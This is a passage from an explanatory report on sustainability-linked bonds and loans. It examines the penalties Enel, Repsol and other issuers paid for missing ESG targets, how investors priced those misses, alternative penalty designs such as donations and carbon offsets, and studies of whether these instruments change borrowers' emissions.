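The Polish refiner PKN Orlen also missed targets and had to pay step-ups on two bonds tied to its ESG rating, according to GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good*. Bloomberg Tax reports misses by Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, and the car rental company Europcar. Europcar had to pay a higher coupon, according to GlobalCapital's *Rigour is route for SLB market to survive huge wave*. The first issuers to miss targets, in 2022 and 2023, were electricity companies, but IPE (2025) reports that companies in many other industries have since missed theirs.

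The table makes failure look more common than it is, because missed targets get more news coverage than met ones. Tesco met its target, and *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition*, a stock exchange notice of July 2, 2026, states that the bond's coupon will stay at 0.375%. General Mills also met its target comfortably.

Most of these penalties don't depend on how far the company fell short. Public Power Corporation came within four percentage points of its target and pays an extra 50 bp. Axpo missed its goals by 34%, according to IPE, and pays at most 34 bp. A flat penalty gives a company just short of its target a reason to make the remaining cuts, but gives one far behind no reason to narrow the gap. Splitting the penalty among several targets helps a little. L&Q met its energy efficiency and affordable housing targets but missed a third, so its coupon rose by only 12.5 bp.

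Half of Air France-KLM's €1 billion in bonds fell due on May 31, 2026, five months after the end of the year being tested, so a higher coupon would have applied only briefly. Business Travel News Europe reports that the company instead owed a "redemption premium" of €750 per bond at repayment. If each bond has a face value of €100,000, a common size, the premium is 0.75% of face value, the same as two years of the 37.5 bp step-up on the other half, and each half costs the company €3.75 million.

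A2A's higher coupon starts with the first interest period after the company publishes its sustainability statement, and interest periods begin on March 16. Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target, triggers 25bps coupon step-up* cites AFII as saying that the auditor's statement was dated March 31, 2025. That was about two weeks after the 2025 interest period began, so investors would start to earn the extra interest only in March 2026.

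Repsol's result depended on how it calculated carbon intensity, the emissions from each unit of energy. Ugnius Litvinskis's *The merits and mechanics of sustainability-linked bonds* explains that Repsol introduced a new method in 2024. Under the new method, it had cut carbon intensity by 16.3% and met its target, but under the method in use when it sold the bond, the cut was 11%, one percentage point short. Repsol maintained that the new method was consistent with the bond's terms but said it would pay the step-up voluntarily, in recognition of what investors expected.

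Repsol will pay bondholders roughly €4.9 million by July 2029, though it did not owe them this money if it was right about the terms. Another company could have kept the money and reported that it had comfortably met its target, and anyone counting missed targets would probably have recorded this one as met.

### Enel

The extra interest Enel pays each year for missing its target is more than the known costs of all the other misses in the table combined.

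The target required Enel to cut the carbon intensity of its power generation to below 148 grams per kilowatt hour in 2023. It fell to 160 grams, 8% above the limit. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* points out that this was still a 30% cut in one year, which implies a 2022 figure of about 229 grams. The Science Based Targets initiative had required only 246 grams for 2023. But part of the fall came from the sale of Enel's Russian business, whose fossil fuel plants can keep running under another owner.

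After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian and Spanish governments made power companies run their coal plants longer and harder than planned, to prevent energy shortages. Enel stated categorically that it would have met the target if this hadn't happened. Investment Magazine's *SLBs and the often tenuous link to sustainability* reports that Enel repeated the explanation in its 2025 financing framework.

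This is plausible, since Public Power Corporation missed its target for much the same reason. But it is also the explanation that suits Enel best, and Enel had earlier emphasized different factors. In May 2023, before the result was known, a spokesperson told S&P Global that a miss would be due to outside factors such as rain levels, which affect hydropower, and the wider economic situation.

Enel disclosed the miss in April 2024 in its 500-page sustainability report. GlobalCapital found the disclosure "full and clear" but noted that Enel made no separate public statement and refused interviews on the subject. In January, when it must already have known it would miss the target, the company had sold another €1.75 billion of sustainability-linked bonds.

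The step-up applied to ten bonds, which made up about a third of the €29.5 billion of sustainability-linked bonds Enel had issued. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* reports an estimate of €83 million in total extra interest, while GlobalCapital puts the maximum at about €96 million if no bond is repaid early. Enel had predicted about €80 million.

The episode also shows how much of the penalty investors had expected. Enel also had bonds that did not depend on this target but carried much the same default risk, so any difference in price movements between the two groups on the day of the news was probably due to the penalty. Bloomberg reports that a linked bond due in 2027 did better than a comparable unlinked one. Across all the affected bonds, the gap averaged 0.59%, according to IPE.

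The remaining penalties were worth 0.8% to 0.9% of the bonds' face value, before discounting. A jump of 0.59% is about two-thirds of that, which suggests that investors had previously priced in at most about a third of the penalty. This estimate is rough because it averages bonds with different lifetimes, but it implies that most investors gave little weight to AFII's warning the year before that Enel was likely to miss its target.

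Reactions elsewhere were weaker. S&P Global found no notable response to Public Power Corporation's miss, though investors may have adjusted gradually beforehand. Net Zero Investor's *Swiss energy producer Axpo misses SLB targets, triggers coupon step-up* reports that Axpo's bonds had not yet repriced. Across the market, Long and colleagues find that prices move little and inconsistently when issuers disclose their progress.

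### What happened to the targets tested in 2025?

No complete count of the 2025 tests appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest substitute is a statement by Grover Burthey of PIMCO, a large bond fund manager, that most bonds with a 2025 test remained on track. He is quoted in Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition*, which was published after Accor and Air France-KLM disclosed their misses. Burthey gave no figures, and bonds that were on track could still miss their targets.

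The same article reports that four of the 17 bonds AFII analysed in 2024, or 24%, missed their targets. AFII seems to have expected a similar share. In a forecast for 24 bonds, reported in Sustainable Investor's *Over Half of SLBs Likely to Hit Targets*, it judged that 14 had met their targets or probably would, four had an even chance and three were unlikely to. If two of the four bonds with an even chance missed, there would be five misses among these 21 bonds, which is also 24%.

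A miss rate of about one in four is not rare, and it falls within the 14% to 39% range that Feldhütter and colleagues predicted. But the sample is very small, at 17 bonds. Even if they were chosen at random and their results were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. The count of four misses may also be incomplete for the period, since L&Q, Axpo, A2A, Europcar and Legrand all disclosed misses in 2024 or the first half of 2025.

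If a quarter of the 250 bonds tested in 2025 missed their targets, there should be about 60 more penalties. The cases in the table with a 2025 test cover only a handful of bonds. The 2025 group may have done much better than the earlier one, as PIMCO's statement would suggest, or dozens of smaller issuers may have missed their targets and few people besides their bondholders noticed. By July 2026, Barclays saw opportunities to profit from bonds whose issuers miss their targets, according to Greg Ritchie's *Los bonos sostenibles premian ahora a quien anticipa incumplimientos* (2026).

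The broadest data come from an earlier draft of the study by Long and colleagues, which used documents from a database run by the Luxembourg Green Exchange. Of the 531 yearly observations in which it was clear whether an issuer was on track, they classified 58% as "not on track". This is more than twice AFII's miss rate, but it includes delayed progress as well as missed targets. An issuer can be behind in 2023 and still meet its target in 2025, and a bond that is behind schedule for three years can count three times.

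In a sample of more than 800 bonds, the draft also identifies 419 cases in which an issuer missed the expected deadline for a required progress report for the first time, though some reports may never have reached the database. The Climate Bonds Initiative found much better reporting, but only among large issuers. If the contracts resemble General Mills's, which raises the coupon when the company fails to publish an outside verification, some of these issuers may have owed a penalty just for failing to report.

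Even a full count would be hard to interpret. IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* predicts that issuers will respond to the misses of 2025 by setting "more realistic ambitions". If so, the miss rate could fall in later years even if no company tried harder.

### Outside shocks and companies' own choices

Companies that miss a target usually blame events outside their control. That explanation is most convincing for Enel and Greece's Public Power Corporation, because neither could reasonably have planned for a war when it chose its target. Public Power Corporation burned more lignite, a low-grade coal, "in order to safeguard security of supply" during the energy crisis.

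The explanation is only partly convincing for others. Axpo blamed geopolitical trouble in energy markets, a shortage of skilled workers and slow approval of new projects. It published its plans for these bonds in January 2022, when slow permits were already a familiar problem for wind and solar developers in Europe.

Air France-KLM cited late deliveries of new aircraft, engine problems on its Airbus A220s and, for geopolitical reasons, longer flights on some routes. The engine problems were probably bad luck. But the company sold the bonds in January 2023, almost a year after European airlines lost access to Russian airspace, so it could have allowed for at least some of the detours.

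According to Bloomberg's *L&Q Incurs Penalty on $400 Million of Bonds as ESG Target Missed* (2024), L&Q's emissions rose partly because it stopped buying renewable electricity for a time when prices soared in 2022. L&Q chose to save money, which may well have been the right decision for a housing association during a cost-of-living crisis. A penalty of £375,000 a year was evidently not enough to prevent it. General Mills met its target largely through contracts for renewable power, so both results depended on a purchase that a company can start or stop.

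A2A seems to have known well in advance that it would miss its target. Net Zero Investor reports that the company's strategy updates in early 2024 put it on course for less renewable capacity than the bond required, and AFII considered a miss "near certain" from then on. If A2A could still have raised its planned capacity, it chose to pay an extra 25 bp instead. According to AFII, Accor gave no detailed explanation.

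Outside shocks therefore account for only a minority of the companies but most of the money, because Enel's penalty is so large. Nicholas Pfaff of ICMA told S&P Global that when a war causes a miss, it is "perfectly normal" for issuers and investors to discuss changing the deal, but Enel and Public Power Corporation still paid the full step-up.

Investors seem to care why a target was missed. S&P Global quotes Pilar Auguets of the rating agency Fitch, who saw no material selling of Public Power Corporation's bond by sustainability funds. Auguets thought investors would have been more likely to sell if the company's own performance had caused the miss.

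A missed target shows that success was not guaranteed, but it doesn't prove that the target was ambitious. A company can miss an easy target by not trying, and L&Q could have reduced its emissions by continuing to buy renewable power. This weakens a popular defence of the market, that misses are proof of ambition. GlobalCapital made this argument in 2023, and analysts at Sustainable Fitch said the same of Enel, according to IPE.

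### Loans

All of these cases are bonds, although loans are the larger market. The *Sustainable Finance Report* from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a trade body for banks, puts European sustainability-linked and green loans at €288 billion in 2025. Companies and governments in the EU raised about €14 billion from sustainability-linked bonds that year, based on figures in Folker de Witte's *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the margin on sustainability-linked loans has gone up or down.

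The best companies to look at are those that missed a bond target and also have sustainability-linked loans. Accor has a credit facility whose margin falls by 0.83 bp if the company meets certain goals and rises by the same amount if it misses them. That would be €83,000 a year on €1 billion of borrowing, and Accor had not drawn on the facility. It described the margin as "stable" at the end of 2025, the year it missed both of its bond targets. Perhaps the loan has different goals, or the lenders had not yet received the 2025 results.

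Enel told S&P Global in 2023 that missing a target would also raise the cost of its sustainability-linked loans and credit facilities, but that the effect would be "considerably less relevant" than for its bonds. L&Q has sustainability targets in most of its secured loans and credit facilities, and Air France-KLM signed two such facilities in 2023. The public accounts of their bond penalties do not cover what happened to the margins on these loans.

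Confidentiality and the small sums involved both help explain the missing record. A company whose interest bill runs to hundreds of millions has little reason to mention a change of €83,000 in its annual report. But a bond issuer has to announce a higher coupon, because it changes what every bondholder receives. Because loans are tested again each year, a loan's margin may also rise and fall before anyone outside hears about it.

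The miss rate for bonds may be a poor guide to the rate for loans. De Witte suggests that issuers able to make their commitments in private may turn to the loan market. If the companies least sure of meeting their targets choose loans, loans could have more misses than bonds. But a borrower can renegotiate a loan more easily than a bond, and a company that gets an easier target before the test will not be counted as a miss.

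## Who receives the penalty, and does that matter?

Investors in a typical sustainability-linked bond earn more when the issuer misses its target. Tesco met its emissions target, so the coupon on its bond maturing in 2029 stayed at 0.375%. Repsol missed its target and agreed to pay the penalty, so the coupon on its 2029 bond rose from 0.375% to 0.625% on July 6, 2026, according to LGT Wealth Management's *Market View*. An investor with €100,000 in each bond now earns €375 a year from Tesco and €625 from Repsol.

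Because investors receive the extra interest when a company misses its target, they could profit by buying bonds whose issuers are likely to miss. They could also have less reason to press companies to succeed. Or the extra interest could compensate them for a loss that the miss causes. There is some evidence that investors can profit from misses and weak evidence that they value the compensation. Nobody appears to have measured whether they press companies less.

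### Buying bonds that are likely to miss

An investor profits from a missed target by expecting it before the rest of the market does. *Renta fija*, Repsol's list of its bonds, shows that the penalty on the 2029 bond adds 25 bp in each of three years, or €0.75 per €100 of face value. If most investors had seen a 20% chance of a miss, they would have paid about €0.15 for the possible penalty. Someone who foresaw the miss could have bought at that price and gained €0.60, or €60,000 on a €10 million holding.

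Barclays saw opportunities of this kind in July 2026. Ritchie reported the bank's view eight days after Repsol's coupon rose, under a headline that translates as "Sustainable bonds now reward those who anticipate missed targets".

The best evidence that this can work comes from Enel. In October 2023, the bonds that later paid a step-up traded at similar prices to the company's other bonds, and sometimes lower ones, according to GlobalCapital. Their prices rose when Enel confirmed that it had missed the target. Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* (2023) had reported that investors had already priced in the step-up, because the bonds yielded less than Enel bonds that had met their targets. But if investors had fully priced it in, Enel's confirmation should not have raised the bonds' prices.

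Buying sustainability-linked bonds indiscriminately would probably not have worked. On average, investors paid 52 cents per $100 for possible penalties that Feldhütter and colleagues valued at 10 to 30 cents. A buyer therefore has to pick the right issuers, but each issuer knows its own plans better than outsiders do and can still change the result.

These trades could also turn bond prices into a useful public estimate of whether a company will meet its targets, if investors research which companies will miss. The think tank AFII wants investors to estimate whether governments will meet their climate targets too, and to challenge the governments they doubt to issue a sustainability-linked bond. Its chief executive, Ulf Erlandsson, thinks the market needs a "cold, calculating, hedge fund mindset". GlobalCapital doubts that many sustainable investors want to make money this way, since most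 of them buy these bonds to do good.

### Is the extra interest compensation?

Supporters of these bonds describe the step-up as a hedge. If a company falls behind on its climate plans, something may be wrong with its management or strategy, and its bonds could lose value. The higher coupon would then offset some of that loss.

GlobalCapital compares this with an older type of European corporate bond, whose coupon rose by 125 bp if the issuer lost its investment-grade credit rating. Investors accepted a lower yield in exchange for this protection because a downgrade would reduce the value of their bonds.

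A missed sustainability target doesn't seem to frighten investors in the same way. The prices of Enel's other bonds, which had no step-up, hardly moved on the news, in line with the weak reactions that Long and colleagues found across the market. An investor at the asset manager Ostrum told Sustainable Investor that missed targets create an "ESG risk premium" that makes a company's later bonds more expensive for it to issue. If this is right, the hedge has some value, but the price evidence so far offers little support for it.

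The gap between what investors paid for possible penalties and what those penalties were worth could be an insurance premium, as Feldhütter and colleagues suggest. But the gap looks different when they separate bonds with emissions targets from the rest:

| Assumption about the issuer after the sale | Extra paid per $100, emissions targets | Extra paid per $100, other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Same effort as before | −3 cents | 63 cents |
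| More effort | 14 cents | 85 cents |
| More effort and steadier progress | 15 cents | 86 cents |

Only the estimates of 85 and 86 cents are statistically distinguishable from zero, so there is no clear sign that investors use these bonds as insurance against climate risk, the purpose one would most expect.

Feldhütter and colleagues explain why the hedge might fail for emissions. Factories produce more in an economic boom, so their emissions rise and companies are more likely to miss their targets. Investors then receive the penalty when they are already doing well, whereas a hedge should pay out in bad times. But if higher emissions lead to climate disasters that damage the economy, the penalty would come in bad times. The two effects may roughly cancel out.

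### Do investors stop pressing for success?

A fund with €50 million of Repsol's bond will receive an extra €375,000 over three years because Repsol missed its target. Before the test, such a fund would have had a financial reason to hope that Repsol failed, and no financial reason to spend staff time helping it succeed. That conflict mostly ends after the test, because Repsol owes the extra interest even if it later catches up.

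Funds with an environmental or social label held 60% of Public Power Corporation's bond, according to Euromoney, and did not sell in large numbers after the company missed its target. The extra 50 bp may have persuaded some of them to keep the bond, but a fund that keeps a bond can still complain to the issuer.

The loss may also be small because bond investors had little influence to begin with. GlobalCapital argues that technology, competition and regulation mainly determine whether companies replace polluting equipment. If so, a fund that stops pressing for a new power station changes very little.

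Erik Bennike of the pension fund PensionDanmark told IPE he had a different worry. He welcomed Enel's missed target as "a proof of concept" but feared that companies with unrealistic targets might become discouraged and stop trying. This could happen no matter who received the penalty.

### Does the recipient affect the issuer's incentive?

Defenders of the usual design can argue that a penalty costs the issuer the same amount whoever receives it. A company that would lose $5 million by missing its target should be willing to spend just as much to meet it whether the penalty would go to a hedge fund or a hospital.

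This is correct if the company is certain to pay. Otherwise, its decision depends on the penalty it expects to pay after any waiver, recalculation or dispute. If it has an even chance of persuading its creditors to drop a $5 million penalty, the penalty affects its decision as much as a certain one of $2.5 million.

Creditors who would receive the penalty have a reason to refuse a borrower's request to relax its target. Suppose a company with Repsol's penalty expects to miss its target and asks its bondholders for another year to meet it. By agreeing, they could give up €0.75 per €100. If the penalty were a donation to charity, they would give up nothing and might agree to stay on good terms with the company. Bondholders who expect a payment also have a reason to check the company's figures and question any change of baseline that makes the target easier to meet.

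Enel's case suggests that a company also has its own reasons to pay investors what they expect. Its bonds had a clause that let it change the baseline if an event outside its control stopped it from reaching the target, and Euromoney thought the war in Ukraine should qualify. Enel said it would not use the clause. It had relied entirely on sustainability-linked bonds for its senior unsecured borrowing since 2019, and using the clause would have damaged investors' confidence in them. Repsol paid a penalty that it believed the terms did not require. Both companies owed the money to investors they would want to borrow from again, which gave them a reason to pay that they would not have had if the money were owed to a charity.

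The same self-interest can make investors too strict. Bondholders who hope for a step-up have a financial reason to vote against even a fair correction of the baseline, such as an adjustment for a factory the company has bought.

Paying the penalty to investors makes them less eager for the company to meet its target but more eager to enforce the contract. The second effect probably matters more in a bond, because investors can do little to cut a company's emissions but can refuse to waive the penalty.

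### The bank that earns more from a client's failure

Banks also face a reputational risk, because the public may know which bank arranged a loan. Norton Rose Fulbright's *An ESG Loans insights report*, a law firm's review of loan terms, notes that a lender may not want to be seen profiting from a borrower's poor sustainability performance. Some contracts therefore require lenders to give the extra interest to charity. In others, the borrower sets the money aside for an agreed green project, though some lenders keep it.

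Giving away the increase does not remove the bank's interest in failure. Take the earlier example of a $1 billion loan with a 1.50% margin and a 5 bp adjustment in either direction:

| Terms | Lenders keep after success | Lenders keep after a miss | Gain from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down 5 bp, lenders keep the increase | $14.5 million | $15.5 million | $1 million |
| Up or down 5 bp, increase goes to charity | $14.5 million | $15 million | $0.5 million |
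| Down 10 bp for success, no increase | $14 million | $15 million | $1 million |
| Up 5 bp for a miss, increase goes to charity, no discount | $15 million | $15 million | None |

With a charity clause, lenders still benefit from a missed target because they avoid giving the discount. A loan with only a discount gives the lender the same financial interest in failure as an ordinary two-way ratchet, even though the lender never charges the borrower extra for failing. Only the last version makes lenders indifferent to whether the borrower meets the target.

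A charity clause could also make lenders less willing to offer discounts. Norton Rose Fulbright found, to its surprise, that margin adjustments varied more widely in two-way loans than in loans with only a discount. The firm suggests that lenders may allow a bigger discount if they also have a chance of earning more. If lenders had to give the increase away, they would lose that reason to allow a bigger discount.

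### Other uses for the money

Bonds that only reward success are rare. Feldhütter and colleagues found eight among 722, compared with 427 whose coupon could only rise and 68 whose coupon could rise or fall. Thomä lists a lower cost of capital after success as one attraction of these bonds. A reward would be easier to present to the public than a penalty, but investors would still earn more if the company missed its target.

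The other options take the money away from investors, and each has its own weakness:

| What the company does after a miss | Do investors gain from the miss? | Who has a financial reason to enforce payment? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a higher rate | Yes | Investors | Investors may resist fair corrections |
| Loses a promised rate cut | Yes | Investors | Same conflict as a higher rate, but less visible |
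| Gives to charity | No | The charity, if it has a right to the money | The gift may replace one the company already planned |
| Buys carbon offsets | No | Usually nobody | Cheap offsets may do little for the climate |
| Spends more on the missed goal | No | Usually nobody | The company may count spending it already planned |

A company whose penalty is a donation to charity may lose nothing if it can choose the charity. Suppose it already gives $1 million a year to a conservation group and the penalty is $1 million. It could name the same group and cancel its usual gift. The contract could prevent this by naming a charity that the company has never funded and giving that charity the right to demand payment. Norton Rose Fulbright warns that in a loan, lenders may become responsible for checking that the charity does good work and spends the money as intended.

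Carbon offsets are certificates for emissions that someone else has avoided or removed. They could make the penalty depend on the size of the miss, which a flat step-up doesn't do. If a company exceeded its emissions limit by 50,000 tonnes and had to buy one offset per tonne at $10, it would pay $500,000, or $1 million if it missed by twice as much. But the company would look for the cheapest certificates, so the contract would need a quality standard or a minimum price.

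A penalty that the company must spend on the missed goal is the easiest kind to dilute, though it seems the most useful because it could finance the equipment the company failed to install. Suppose a company must spend $5 million on cutting emissions but had already budgeted $4 million for new boilers. If it can count the boilers, the penalty costs it only $1 million more, and even that buys equipment it keeps. Lenders would have to check how the company spent the money and what it would have spent anyway.

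None of these options gives investors a financial reason to want the company to meet its target. They would have one only if they lost money when the company missed it, as holders of catastrophe bonds do after a disaster. But if the company kept that money, it would profit from missing its own target.

### Bonds that never pay the penalty to investors

Some investors accept bonds whose penalty goes to someone else. Feldhütter and colleagues found 62 bonds, worth $11.3 billion, whose issuers must donate money or buy carbon offsets if they miss a target. These make up 9% of the bonds they counted but only 4% of the total value.

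The label premium of 1.9 bp comes from 24 of these bonds, sold by 18 companies. Most of the largest issuers were Japanese, including the cosmetics company Shiseido and the airline ANA.

The premium is small and uncertain. Feldhütter and colleagues put it at 4 to 7 bp in a September 2023 draft and later revised it to 1 to 2 bp for the market as a whole. The sustainability-linked bonds in their wider sample were also newer, with an average age of 1.1 years compared with 5.9 for the conventional bonds, and traded more often. Investors generally pay a little more for bonds that are easy to sell, which could account for part of a 1.9 bp difference. The issuers also had better credit ratings than those of other sustainability-linked bonds, and the premium shrank by about 1.6 bp for each step down in rating, so a less creditworthy company might get no premium.

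The result shows that such bonds can sell at roughly the price of an ordinary bond, but not that investors prefer a donation to a payment, since they also pay more for bonds when the penalty they would receive is larger.

Issuers gave Feldhütter and colleagues two reasons for donating the penalty instead of paying it to investors. The first was that paying investors after a failure gives them the wrong incentives. The second was that if a bond's interest depends on a sustainability target, some investors may have to account for the bond as a derivative and regularly update its value to the market price. A donation avoids this because the bond's own payments never change. The existence of these bonds therefore doesn't prove that issuers worry about investors' incentives.

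Investors pay in advance for the chance of earning a step-up, but they have no reason to pay for the chance that a charity will receive a donation, so an issuer that promises a donation gets only the label premium at the sale. On a $500 million ten-year bond, a premium of 1.9 bp saves $95,000 a year, or $950,000 in total. If the promised donation is smaller than that, about 0.19% of the bond's face value, the company saves money overall even if it is certain to miss its target. A donation as large as General Mills's maximum penalty of $6.9 million would cost it far more than the label saves.

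## Do borrowers behave differently after signing?

When a company sells a sustainability-linked bond and then cuts its emissions, the bond may have caused the cuts, or the company may have already planned them and sold the bond for that reason. Companies that expect to improve anyway have the most to gain from signing, since they can collect any discount and don't expect to pay a penalty. Companies that sign would therefore probably improve faster than those that don't, even if the contracts had no effect.

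Borrowers already differed from other companies before signing. *Do green and sustainability-linked bank loans enable green innovation?* (Gibbon, 2025) found that companies with sustainability-linked loans had set their targets before borrowing. Their emissions then fell, but they did not file more green patents. *Issuance and Design of Sustainability-Linked Loans* reports that most of these loans went to companies with low ESG risk.

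### What a comparison can and cannot remove

Most researchers use difference-in-differences. Suppose a group of companies cut emissions by 5% annually before selling bonds and by 11% annually afterwards, while companies without bonds increased their annual cuts from 4% to 6% over the same years. The issuers' annual cuts grew by 6 percentage points and the others' by 2, so the estimated effect of the bonds is 4 points.

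The subtraction removes permanent differences between the groups and any shock that hits both equally, such as a pandemic. It cannot remove a change that affects only the issuers at about the time they sign. For example, a power company might decide in 2021 to close a coal plant, sell a bond in 2022 and close the plant in 2023. Its emissions would look normal before the sale and drop afterwards, so the drop would be counted as an effect of the bond, even though the plant would have closed anyway.

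Researchers usually check whether the two groups were improving at similar rates before the sale. That check identifies companies that were already improving faster, but not the power company, whose decision had yet to affect its emissions. Matching each borrower with a company of similar size, profits and industry has the same weakness, because outsiders cannot match companies on unannounced plans.

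### Bonds and carbon intensity

Berrada and colleagues report the clearest evidence of an effect. They identified 100 listed companies that had sold sustainability-linked bonds by February 2022, some through subsidiaries, and compared them with thousands of others that had not sold one, or not yet. Their main measure was carbon intensity, which they calculated as scope 1 and 2 emissions divided by revenue.

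Carbon intensity fell by about 6% a year on average across the sample. After issuers sold their bonds, their intensity fell about 6 percentage points a year faster than other companies', or 7 points when the researchers counted only bonds with environmental targets. These estimates allow for differences in size, profitability, debt and market valuation, and for permanent differences between companies. With its margin of error, the 6-point estimate ranges from roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points.

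Issuers did not differ significantly from other companies before the sale, and the gap opened only in the following year. This suggests that the gap did not come from an earlier trend, but the check was coarse. The researchers grouped together all years more than one year before the sale, so a trend that began shortly before it would be hard to see. They also had only about 170 yearly observations after a sale, fewer than two per issuer.

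A bigger problem is the use of revenue in the measure. The averages that Berrada and colleagues publish for emissions and for carbon intensity tell different stories:

| Average yearly change | Issuers after the sale | All other observations |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions divided by revenue | −13% | −5% |
| Emissions | −3% | −2% |
| Revenue, implied by the two rows above | about +11% | about +3% |

The gap is 8 points for intensity but only 1 point for emissions. These are raw averages, and the implied revenue growth is approximate, but most of the issuers' apparent advantage seems to come from faster sales growth. Utilities and producers of basic materials sold more than a third of the bonds in the wider sample, and energy prices rose sharply during these years. A power company that burned the same amount of coal but sold its electricity at twice the price would halve its carbon intensity.

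Berrada and colleagues control for industry and year, but not for a price surge that hit particular industries in particular years. When they tested emissions themselves, most estimates pointed to faster cuts after the sale, but only one was statistically significant. The seven-point result is therefore much better evidence that issuers' carbon intensity fell than that the bonds reduced emissions.

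### Loans and ESG scores

*Green versus sustainable loans* (Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova, 2023) reports the most favourable result for loans. It matched 56 listed European borrowers with 238 similar companies and followed their ESG scores, which run from 0 to 100. Borrowers with larger loans relative to their assets improved more. A loan worth an extra 18% of assets was associated with a score 8.7 points higher after two or more years. The average loan was worth about 10% of assets, which implies a rise of about 5 points.

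The improvement came mainly after larger loans, as one would expect if borrowers were responding to the interest at stake. But the loans' dates raise a doubt. The scores end in 2019, so only loans made by 2017 can show an effect after two years. The full European data contain 46 of these, but 29 were made from 2014 to 2016, before banks were making many sustainability-linked loans.

A likely explanation is that banks added sustainability terms to some of these loans after making them. Kleymenova, Li and Li (2025), in *Financial Innovation via Sustainable Lending*, describe a case in which the American energy company CMS Energy added such terms to an existing five-year credit facility. If many of the early European loans were similar, some borrowers' scores may have risen before their contracts had any targets. That would be evidence that good performers signed up, not that signing improved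 their performance.

### Two drafts with different findings

Du, Harford and Shin reported in the 2023 draft of *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* that the loans neither gave borrowers better terms nor improved their ESG performance. Banks that made the loans attracted more deposits, so most of the benefits seemed to go to lenders. The researchers found no evidence that banks lent mainly to low-risk borrowers.

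The March 2026 draft of *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2026) reverses that last finding and complicates the one about deposits. It uses loans made from 2016 to 2024 to compare each sustainability-linked borrower with companies that took out ordinary loans in the same country, industry and year. The sustainability-linked borrowers were already less likely to default before they signed. In the matched sample, companies with a default probability one percentage point higher were about 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a sustainability-linked loan.

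These borrowers also defaulted less often after signing, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Du and colleagues controlled for each company's credit rating three months before the loan. They conclude that banks had picked companies that were already safer and that the contracts had not made them safer.

In the new draft, banks that made the loans early still gained deposits, but banks that started later lost them, and the average effect was negative. Du and colleagues suggest depositors had become more suspicious of greenwashing. Banks may still have other reasons to offer the loans. Kleymenova and colleagues found that banks leading such deals gained market share the following year, mostly abroad, by keeping old clients and winning new ones.

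Du and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on whether the loans change behaviour. The credit results offer little support for this, because a loan tied to emissions or workplace injuries is not designed to prevent defaults. A borrower could halve its emissions because of the loan and still be just as likely to default. The 2023 finding on ESG performance is more relevant, and Auzepy and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

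### Disclosed and undisclosed terms

Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *ESG Lending* that the results depend on how much the public can learn about a loan. They searched loan databases, news coverage and company reports for details of 1,831 sustainability-linked loans made between 2016 and 2021. For 37% of the loans, they could not find a measurable KPI or how it affected the interest rate.

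They then followed the ESG scores of 313 borrowers that had disclosed such details and 138 that had not. Before the loan, both groups scored higher than other companies. Afterwards, the borrowers with disclosed terms roughly kept their lead, while the others' scores fell by 2.5 to 3 points relative to companies without such loans, a loss of about 30% of their lead.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with several methods. In one, they paired each borrower with a company that had a similar score and recent trend. The scores of borrowers with disclosed terms then rose slightly, but their emissions relative to revenue did not improve. For borrowers with undisclosed terms, both measures got worse.

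Kim and colleagues infer that open borrowers use the loans to certify good performance they have achieved, while secretive ones use them as empty labels. They also argue that a label may replace real effort by satisfying people who would otherwise demand it. Alternatively, companies that expect bad results may keep their targets quiet. In that case, disclosure would predict performance without affecting it, and requiring every borrower to publish its terms might change very little.

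In *Do sustainable loans deliver?*, De Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella (2026) compared 196 sustainability-linked loans made between 2018 and 2022 with more than 3,600 conventional ones. They found no significant effect on borrowers' emissions over the next three years. Disclosing a measurable environmental KPI made no significant difference to emissions either.

It did raise environmental scores, by up to 8 points after three years according to SDA Bocconi, the business school where de Novellis works. Only 44 of the loans had such KPIs, and de Novellis and colleagues warn that their design is not a natural experiment. Still, higher scores without lower emissions suggest that rating agencies may be rewarding what companies publish.

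### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Debt signed | Measure | Change after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | Bonds, 2018–2022 | Emissions relative to revenue | Fell 6 to 7 points a year faster |
| Dursun-de Neef and colleagues | European loans, 2014–2019 | ESG scores | Improved |
| Du and colleagues, 2023 draft | Loans | ESG performance | No improvement |
| Kim and colleagues, disclosed terms | Loans, 2016–2021 | ESG scores and emissions relative to revenue | Little or no change |
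| Kim and colleagues, undisclosed terms | Loans, 2016–2021 | ESG scores and emissions relative to revenue | Got worse |
| de Novellis and colleagues | Loans, 2018–2022 | Emissions | No significant change |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, because an ESG score can rise while a company's emissions stay the same. If the loan's KPI is the score, the company has a direct financial reason to raise it.

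The two studies of carbon intensity disagree less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues found no change in its level among borrowers with disclosed terms. Berrada and colleagues also found no significant change in the level among bond issuers, and saw improvement only in the yearly percentage change. A faster yearly fall should eventually lower the level, but they had few years of data after each bond sale, and the heaviest emitters dominate their measure of the level.

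Bonds could change borrowers' behaviour more than loans, because bond targets are public. But the companies least sure of meeting their targets may choose loans, in which case bond issuers would perform better on their targets even if neither type of debt affected behaviour.

The period each study covers also matters. Dursun-de Neef and colleagues' data end in 2019, when this kind of lending was still small, and early borrowers may have been unusually committed. The later studies cover the 2021 boom, when many more companies signed, and years when the pandemic and the energy crisis disrupted both emissions and revenue.

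### How could such a small penalty work?

The penalties examined earlier were less than 1% of a company's yearly interest bill, so on their own they could change only decisions that were already close. Loans typically offer even weaker incentives. Kleymenova and colleagues cite an average adjustment of 4.8 bp for each step in sustainability performance, compared with 14 to 16 bp for each step in the financial measures used in ordinary loans.

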